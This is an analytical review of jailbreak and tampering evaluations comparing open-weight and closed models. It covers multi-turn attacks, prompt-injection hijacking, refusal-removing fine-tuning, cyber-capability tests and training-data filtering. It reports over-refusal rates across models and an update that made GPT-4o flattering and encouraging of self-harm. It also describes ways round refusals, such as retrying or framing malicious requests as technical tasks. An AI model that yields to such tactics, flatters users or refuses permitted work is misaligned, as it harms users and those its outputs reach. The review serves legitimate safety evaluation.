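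The judges mattered even more for two of the attacks. When all three judges had to agree, the success rate fell by 66 points for Foot-in-the-Door and by 50 for Chain of Attack. On the Foot-in-the-Door conversations, the success rate under one of the other judges was less than half the rate under the attack's own judge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges designed for one attack overcount that attack's successes. However, the final column may be too low, because a successful attack counts as a failure if any one of the three judges misses it, and no human check shows by how much.

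With both controls in place, Crescendo led XTeaming by only three points, and XTeaming did better against GPT-5 (25.2% to 18.3%). With 159 requests per model, neither difference is reliable, but Foot-in-the-Door's drop is far too large to be due to chance.

To find out which parts of an attack matter, the researchers replaced the components of one of the five attacks one at a time. The method of writing prompts made the largest difference. The rules for revising a failed prompt, and for deciding whether to continue, retry or start again, made a moderate one. Crescendo and XTeaming, the two leading attacks, write each prompt after reading the model's previous answers, while the other three plan their sequence in advance and revise it only when something fails. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using the model's answers in this way may explain why the two leading attacks did better. This is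 plausible, but the prompt-writing methods also differ in other ways.

Another experiment repeated whole conversations up to 15 times, dropping each request once it had succeeded. One method kept the same general strategy and let the wording vary randomly, while the other worked through a list of different strategies. The first method's success rate rose faster, but both ended at similar levels. Much of the apparent inventiveness in a multi-turn attack may therefore be repetition. Some requests still failed after all 15 runs, which is more evidence that tries are not independent.

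Crescendo succeeded on nearly half the requests with only ten exchanges and three judges, so a large budget is not essential. But all five attacks were conversations, so the study cannot show what the extra turns contribute. Testing that would require the same attacker model to write ten single prompts for each request, each in a new chat, with access to the answers from the earlier chats. If that attacker also succeeded about half the time, the conversation would be adding little.

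### Open-weight and closed targets

Zhang and colleagues also ran Crescendo, XTeaming and a stronger attack of their own against 21 models, with controlled budgets and the same judge throughout. Twelve of the models were open-weight and nine were closed. Averaging the published rates gives:

| Attack | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 63.2% | 45.1% |
| XTeaming | 60.6% | 37.5% |
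| Stronger attack | 81.5% | 57.1% |

The closed models were more resistant on average to all three attacks. This is better evidence of a difference than Cisco's two separate studies, because both kinds of model faced the same attacks on the same requests. But the groups still overlap. Crescendo succeeded 78.6% of the time against GPT-4o, a closed model, more often than against any open-weight model except Mistral's Ministral 3 8B.

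Without two Claude models, the gap between open-weight and closed models shrinks from 18 to 13 points for Crescendo and from 23 to 13 for XTeaming. Reasoning was on for seven of the nine closed models but only three of the twelve open-weight ones. Among the models with reasoning on, the gap was 14 points for Crescendo and 20 for XTeaming, though three open-weight models is a very small sample.

Some of the closed models' resistance may come from filters around them. Zhang and colleagues mention safety classifiers and monitoring for GPT-5 and prompt filtering for Gemini 3 Pro, and they treat the results as measurements of whole systems. Using a single judge adds uncertainty, since its errors could differ between open-weight and closed models.

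Alibaba and Google each had open-weight and closed models in the test, but only Alibaba's closed models resisted Crescendo better than the same company's open-weight ones. Crescendo succeeded 63% and 74% of the time against Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 models, compared with 28% and 36% against its closed Qwen 3.5 models, which belong to a newer generation and had reasoning on. It succeeded 48% and 58% of the time against Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models, compared with 63% and 73% against the closed Gemini 3 models, even though reasoning was on for both.

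## Evaluations that test open and closed models together

In Zhang and colleagues' test of 21 models, the closed models may have resisted attacks partly because of filters around them. Evaluators who test both open and closed models have to decide whether to leave such filters on. A test with the filters on measures the product that customers use, while turning them off, which usually requires the developer's help, brings the test closer to measuring the model itself. Evaluators have made different choices, so their results can seem to conflict when the tests measured different things.

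### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks 56 open-weight and closed models by safety. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes comparisons of AI models, combines five evaluations into one score. Four are versions of public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). The company wrote the fifth, which tests whether common adversarial techniques can overcome a model's refusals. The ranking covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias.

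A model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of 0% but would be useless. The index therefore combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. For example, if refusals had an invented weight of two thirds, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests but answered only half of the harmless ones would score 80. A model that refused 85% and answered 95% would score 88. The first model would rank higher on attack success rate alone, with 5% against 15%.

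Scale AI's *Fortress* describes the benchmark used in one of the five evaluations. The benchmark pairs each of its roughly 1,000 adversarial prompts with a harmless one. Scale AI reports risk and over-refusal scores separately, so readers can see which of the two a model does badly on.

Over-refusal varies widely between models. *RefusalBench*, a May 2026 comparison of 19 models on identical prompts about biological research, found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Nine of the models reliably refused clearly dangerous prompts. Among those nine, according to the *RefusalBench* website, refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 3% for xAI's closed Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

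These benchmarks provide little evidence about how models behave in conversations. The index measures the share of requests a model refuses, not whether its resistance weakens over several turns, and Artificial Analysis has left more sophisticated adversarial techniques to future versions. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a similar test from an industry consortium, lists its use of single artificial prompts and the absence of sustained interactions as limitations.

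### Refusals by the service and refusals by the model

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers (filters on inputs and outputs). It aims to simulate how a motivated actor could use each model. The unequal treatment is correct for that threat model, because someone who downloads a model to get help with a crime has no reason to install a classifier, while a customer of a closed service cannot remove the one that is there. The test even favors open-weight models, because it leaves out retraining, which someone who downloads a model could use to stop it from refusing.

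The results are less useful to a hospital that runs an open-weight model behind its own filter, because its patients would use the model and filter together. They also cannot show whether the weights of closed models resist attacks better than those of open models, because a closed model's score also depends on its filters.

Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the service from refusals by the model. This helps, but it does not show how often the model would refuse on its own. Suppose a closed service receives 100 harmful requests. Its filter blocks 60 before they reach the model, the model refuses 30 of the remaining 40, and the other 10 succeed. The service as a whole has refused 90%. Without the filter, the model might have refused all, some or none of the 60 requests it never received, so its own refusal rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

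An open-weight model that refused 80% of the same requests without a filter could therefore be either more or less resistant than the closed model. To find out, testers would have to send all 100 requests to the closed model with its filter off.

In *RefusalBench*, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than elsewhere, although the uncertainty ranged from about 6 to 78 times after the researchers accounted for similarity between answers from the same model. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same reason code. The researchers concluded that the effect is best attributed to the access path rather than the model weights.

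### Kimi K3 with the other side's safeguards off

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, jointly assessed how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. For comparison, they tested closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most that each model could do (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

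One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model scores points for how close it gets to a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

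| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks before Kimi K3. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best closed models. The network had no active defenders and included a path deliberately built in for the attacker, so a real company's network would usually be harder to break into.

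Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers did not need a jailbreak, so the assessment contains no attack success rate in the sense used for chatbots. It also did not use multi-turn attacks. The tasks were long, but a model working as an agent can exchange hundreds of messages with its software tools without anyone trying to talk it out of a refusal.

A low score in such a test shows limited ability, not resistance. Someone who looked only at the table might think Kimi K3 was the safest choice for the public after GLM-5.2, since it produced less dangerous work than the US models. But customers of the US services don't get the versions in the table. How much help an attacker can get depends on what the model is able to do and on how much of it the safeguards block:

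help available ≈ capability × (1 − share blocked).

If a US service blocked 58% of the work evenly, its ExploitBench score would fall from 76.2% to about 32%, the same as Kimi K3's. If it blocked more, it would offer less help on average than Kimi K3 does with no effective safeguards.

Even so, a low average score can include severe attacks. At a block rate of 90%, the US service's score would be under 8%, far below Kimi K3's. But if blocking were equally likely for every flaw, the service would still achieve arbitrary code execution on about two of the 41 flaws, whereas Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Which model is more dangerous then depends on whether many modest attacks matter more than a few severe ones.

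The assessment did not measure the share blocked. It was also preliminary, and appeared on July 23, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The two institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

### GLM-5.2 and the wording of requests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from earlier that month, used both settings. CAISI ran the capability tests on US models with system-level safeguards off, and the safeguard tests on publicly available versions with them on. It ran the open-weight models on its own servers without adding filters, as a private user would. Every model kept the refusal training in its weights.

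The safeguard tests gave seemingly contradictory results for cyberattacks. CAISI sent each model 30 single-turn requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, first unmodified and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so some of the successes may have been of little use to an attacker. With only 30 requests, a single different response would change the refusal rate by 3.3 percentage points.

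CAISI then gave the models ten ExploitBench tasks, with a limit of 300 messages each, and measured how long they worked before they refused or the service cut them off. GLM-5.2 never refused. It usually declined to help someone who announced a crime, but it built attacks on software when this was set as a technical task. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent such help when a request is not openly malicious.

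This also helps explain a finding by the safety organisation SaferAI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, says that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber work and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. A model can refuse most requests in one test and none in another if the requests differ in how openly they state a harmful purpose.

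In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the US ones. The US models were tested with any specialised classifiers their developers had installed, which may explain part of the difference. The results therefore describe what a user can get from each model as deployed.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, CAISI's term for prompt injection against agents. For each model and situation, CAISI selected the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, so that a lucky result could not inflate the rate. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used a program that kept searching for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. This last result is tentative because it comes from one kind of hijacking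 task and five runs. The search is adaptive, like the ones Nasr and colleagues used, but it is not a multi-turn attack.

CAISI found large differences among the open-weight models it tested, all of which came from Chinese developers. Its summary page, CAISI (2026), adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well the model resists prompt attacks.

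### An open-weight model in the American group

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. CAISI gives no separate success rate for multi-turn attacks.

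This evaluation compared DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, with four American models. Three of them, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4, are closed. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the evaluation doesn't strictly compare open-weight models with closed ones.

CAISI's 8% figure combines the results of the four US models. If all four count equally, gpt-oss responded to at most 32% of the requests, and only if the other three refused everything. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 5% to 12% for the US models and 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's when public jailbreaks were used. If gpt-oss was in that test, an open-weight model resisted about as well as the closed ones, and public weights cannot explain why DeepSeek's models did so badly.

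The Cisco test of eight open-weight models supports the same conclusion. Chang and colleagues found that multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often against DeepSeek v3.1 as against GPT-OSS-20b. Both models have open weights, so the difference must come from something else, such as training, size or age.

TechRepublic also states that CAISI ran all the models locally rather than through their developers' services. That cannot be right for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. How much of the closed models' resistance came from those services is still uncertain, but if CAISI ran gpt-oss locally, none of its resistance came from a developer's service.

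CAISI's announcement quotes the US Commerce Secretary as saying the report makes clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI is part of his department and was following a presidential plan that directs it to evaluate Chinese models. A difference of 94% to 8% is unlikely to be the result of how the figures were presented, but averaging them by country hides the comparison that matters most for openness, between gpt-oss and the closed American models.

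### How far open models trail closed ones

Resistance to attack has to be interpreted alongside capability, so the size of the capability gap between open-weight and closed models matters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures this gap by matching an open-weight model to a closed model with a similar score and counting the months between their releases. AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 allows a similar calculation.

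| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber capabilities | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capabilities | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

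The range describes only the leading open-weight model. On the network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber work even when it came out. Because the network results come from fewer tests, AISI considers them weaker evidence than the short-task results.

Models with similar scores can also differ in reliability. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, rates GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability as roughly equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. However, GLM-5.2 was less reliable than those models and solved no challenges in a set that required long chains of steps. It often completed the early stages but failed to build on them.

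In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimates that the United States leads China by roughly eight months. This estimate compares countries rather than open-weight and closed models, although the two comparisons overlap because the strongest recent open-weight models are Chinese. It also covers general capabilities, whereas AISI's estimate covers only cyber work.

Neither estimate can be projected forward with much confidence. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution, which suggests that open-weight models may take longer to manage the hardest tasks. The Decoder offers a possible reason. A US official has alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and those outputs would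 contain few examples of advanced cyberattacks because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for them. If the allegation is true, the closed model's safeguards may have limited what Kimi K3 could learn.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls.

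A lower price can offset some of the lag, because an attacker can afford more attempts. AISI estimates that one full run of its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, although repetition would not help with steps the model cannot do. Repetition did help with refusals: V4-Pro occasionally declined one of AISI's short tasks, and the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

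### Agreement and remaining confounds

Most of these evaluations indicate that someone who runs a leading open-weight model privately meets less resistance than a customer of the most careful closed services, and that models of the same kind differ greatly. In the tracker by Gray Swan that iAfrica describes, hidden instructions succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nemotron is American, as is gpt-oss, which was in the group that did well in CAISI's DeepSeek test. The two tests used different attacks, so their results can't be used to rank these models, but they give little reason to expect every American open-weight model to be equally resistant.

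Closed services differ just as much. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports what it cost FAR.AI to search four closed models for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The lowest cost was about $58, for Grok 4.5. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost of finding one is listed as more than $14,200 for both.

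Country of origin is harder to separate from openness. In CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, every open-weight model was Chinese and every closed model was American. Any difference between the groups could come from each country's usual safety training, from the filters on the American services, or from what developers do when they plan to release a model's weights. *RefusalBench* found no reliable link between a developer's jurisdiction and refusals, but with only 19 models it could have missed one.

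Open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, so a comparison usually cannot match models on both release date and capability. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are fairly well matched in cyber capability, and CAISI included both in its safeguard tests. But Opus 4.6 ran with its system-level safeguards and GLM-5.2 had none, so even this comparison does not show how well the weights alone resist attack.

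CAISI was well placed to remove that confound because it had versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards off, but it used them only to measure capability. Sending those versions the cyber and biology requests too would have shown how much the models refused on their own and how much the safeguards added. Repeating the comparison with multi-turn attacks would come closer still to answering the question raised by Cisco's figures.

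## Experiments on changing the weights

As the UK AI Security Institute points out, testing only a model's inputs and outputs does not let auditors assess the risks of modifying it. Someone who has downloaded a model can train it further until it stops refusing forbidden requests, or alter its weights in other ways. Researchers call such changes tampering, and they remove the need to find prompts that get past the model's refusals.

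Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI retrained it, the model scored above the human expert level of about 20%. Part of the rise came from extra training in biology and part from removing the refusals. The released version's score therefore did not show what the model could do after a determined owner modified it.

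### Two attackers

Suppose a pharmacy builds a customer chatbot on an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. Attackers outside the pharmacy can't access the weights and can only send messages. The pharmacy can add filters, limit the length of conversations and block users. Against these attackers, the open-weight model is in much the same position as a closed one, and its multi-turn attack success rate matters a great deal. In Cisco's 2025 test, multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against Mistral Large-2 as against GPT-OSS-20b. That difference would help a pharmacy choose between the two, although the pharmacy would still have to test the finished chatbot.

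Another attacker downloads the same model and runs it at home, without filters or monitoring. Retraining can remove the model's refusals. Its earlier resistance to persuasion then makes little difference, and the help this attacker can get depends almost entirely on the model's capabilities.

The safety ranking of two models can therefore reverse when an attacker is able to remove their refusals. Suppose model A could do 60% of what an attacker wants but blocks 90% of requests, while model B could do 30% and blocks 20%. An outsider gets about 6% from A (0.6 × 0.1) and 24% from B (0.3 × 0.8), so A is the safer basis for a chatbot. Someone who removes the refusals gets 60% from A and 30% from B.

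People who run a model at home but don't know how to retrain it can download a copy that somebody else has altered. CBS News reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under a common name for versions without refusals. The count doesn't show how many people use them, and it probably includes many versions of the same few models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A model's resistance in conversation might still slow an unskilled user in the first days after a release, before altered copies appear.

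### Attempts to make refusals permanent

Some developers and researchers have tried to train refusals into a model so firmly that further training cannot remove them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with an added defence. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on every model, with 40 settings of each.

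The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the requests succeeded. Because tampering can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help, they also required the tampered model to keep at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In one case of such damage, Qwen3-8B's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

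Every model had at least one successful attack, with a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. This included a defended model that used circuit breakers, which had held up well against ordinary single-turn attacks. A defence called TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

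Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals. A published ASR applies to the model its developer released. If the pharmacy trains its chatbot on customers' questions, its version may be easier to misuse. Hossain and colleagues chose the settings that did the most damage, though, so ordinary fine-tuning would usually do less.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues worked with gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of the model Cisco tested. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

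The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which lowered its refusal rate to nearly 0% and left its general abilities about the same. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to do as well as possible in cybersecurity. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 (in biology, a version without refusals) and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

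The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No reliable difference from any of the three |
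| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |

On four more biology tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

Extra training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions and tested it on a separate professional set. Its score rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase, and the score stayed below o3's. On five simulated computer networks, every model failed completely without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused any of these tasks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional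 set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but they would be hard to make unnoticed on a live system.

In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level of dangerous capability if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release added little to the risk already posed by existing models.

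The comparison with other open-weight models is biased against gpt-oss because the researchers did not retrain those models. With the same training, they would probably have scored higher, making gpt-oss's lead smaller. The "worst case" for gpt-oss itself is the worst that OpenAI's team managed to produce, and it is more likely to underestimate what the model could do. The training sets were fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model worked with simple tools. An attacker might also gain from training it on biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

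OpenAI invited outside reviewers to comment on the method. One of them, the research organisation METR (2025), made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not examine whether OpenAI should release the weights. It criticised OpenAI for not publishing clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights.

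### What later open models changed

The models in OpenAI's comparison soon had stronger successors. By July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had rated the open-weight GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model newer than o3, in overall capability. According to CBS News, Moonshot claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 does better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

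This makes OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss itself easier to accept, since someone looking for a capable model to misuse now has better options. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues still describe the net new harm from the release as limited. But the study's broader reassurance, that an open-weight model would stay mostly below o3 even after determined retraining, almost certainly no longer holds for the strongest open-weight models, at least in general ability. The American and British governments tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as their developers supplied them, so the scores do not show how much retraining could add.

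Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases. If each new open-weight model scores three points more than the last, every developer can correctly report a small marginal risk, but after six releases the best model scores 18 points above the starting level. They therefore advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

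An attacker can easily retrain a model to give forbidden answers when the knowledge is still in its weights. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach it. This is the idea behind filtering, in which developers remove hazardous documents from the training data.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. One filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set and 9% of the set for a final training stage. A milder filter sent the flagged documents from the final stage to a second program, which kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

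The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. To measure knowledge instead of test-taking tricks, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

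The researchers then tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 305 million tokens of the relevant biology text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles also quickly undid circuit breakers, but it restored none of the filtered knowledge.

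This is a large improvement on other defences, but not a large obstacle in absolute terms. The retraining used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two specialised processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, and note that the question set and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to create.

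The 10,000-step figure also comes from the team that built the models. According to Hossain and colleagues, developers of defences against tampering often report resistance to thousands of steps, but outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues did not test filtering themselves.

Filtered models still did well when the user supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the passage can also read it. That is fair for their test, where one short abstract contained the answer, but less so for a project where the model has to find and combine dozens of technical papers.

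### Later work on filtering

Filtering whole documents also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of about 30. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' ability in biology, a neighbouring subject.

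The 7,000 figure compares ways of training a model from the beginning, so it doesn't measure how much work an attacker would have to do. To measure resistance to tampering, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the finished models on medical text. Restoring the largest model's knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, a method that trains a finished model to forget. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to the computing used to train them. If that trend continues, filtering may protect a very large model less than the results for these small models suggest.

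In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained the model, at intervals, to become worse at predicting medical text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. This test was also on medicine, and the model was far smaller than the leading open-weight ones.

The only result from a major release is discouraging for data filtering. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous content and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues still found gpt-oss about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose data had not had the same cut. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend on the details. One important detail is probably how much text remains, since a model trained on 50 mentions of a fact instead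 of 100 can still learn it. The result is therefore only weak evidence against removing nearly everything on a subject.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering training data seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts appear in a small part of the data, while a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost any of it.

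Results are less certain for models trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may still be able to recover harmful capabilities through fine-tuning. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without this filtering, so the size of any protection is unknown.

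### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter

A programmer repairing a security flaw needs to understand how an attacker would exploit it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive work. O'Brien, the lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he wants to explore how well filters can remove offensive knowledge without harming other software skills.

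*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) offers some evidence that harmless and hazardous knowledge are close together. The researchers marked hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them. In biology, general encyclopedia articles were enough to preserve the model's other abilities. In cybersecurity, the researchers also added 4,173 security documents, because harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous kind and the model would otherwise tend to refuse too much.

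*Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to suppress knowledge inside a model. Among questions the model had originally answered correctly, suppression affected cybersecurity and biology answers similarly, while chemistry answers were unusually easy to suppress. Factual knowledge about hacking may therefore be no harder to suppress than factual knowledge about biology. Across all questions, a strong intervention changed cybersecurity answers only 36% as much as it changed biology and chemistry answers on average, but the model had answered fewer cybersecurity questions correctly to begin with, so it had fewer correct answers to lose.

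Hacking also depends on skills that a test of facts does not measure. When gpt-oss failed at OpenAI's cybersecurity tasks, it was mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon. A model that learns to avoid these mistakes in ordinary programming will probably get better at hacking too. Filtering descriptions of attacks out of the training data would not prevent that, and few developers would give up the programming skills.

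### Altering closed models

Keeping a model's weights private does not guarantee that its refusals will last, because some developers offer fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model on its own servers. Hossain and colleagues describe how customers can craft training data that passes the developer's checks but weakens the model's safeguards.

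But the developer can still inspect the data, limit the training, test the new version before the customer uses it and filter its answers. Hossain and colleagues also tested defences against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. One defence reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on a Llama model. No version of the defences brought the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack. The experiment used open-weight models. A fine-tuning service could impose similar limits on its customers, but nobody can impose them on someone training a private copy.

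A developer can also withdraw a closed model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and Casper and colleagues say people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

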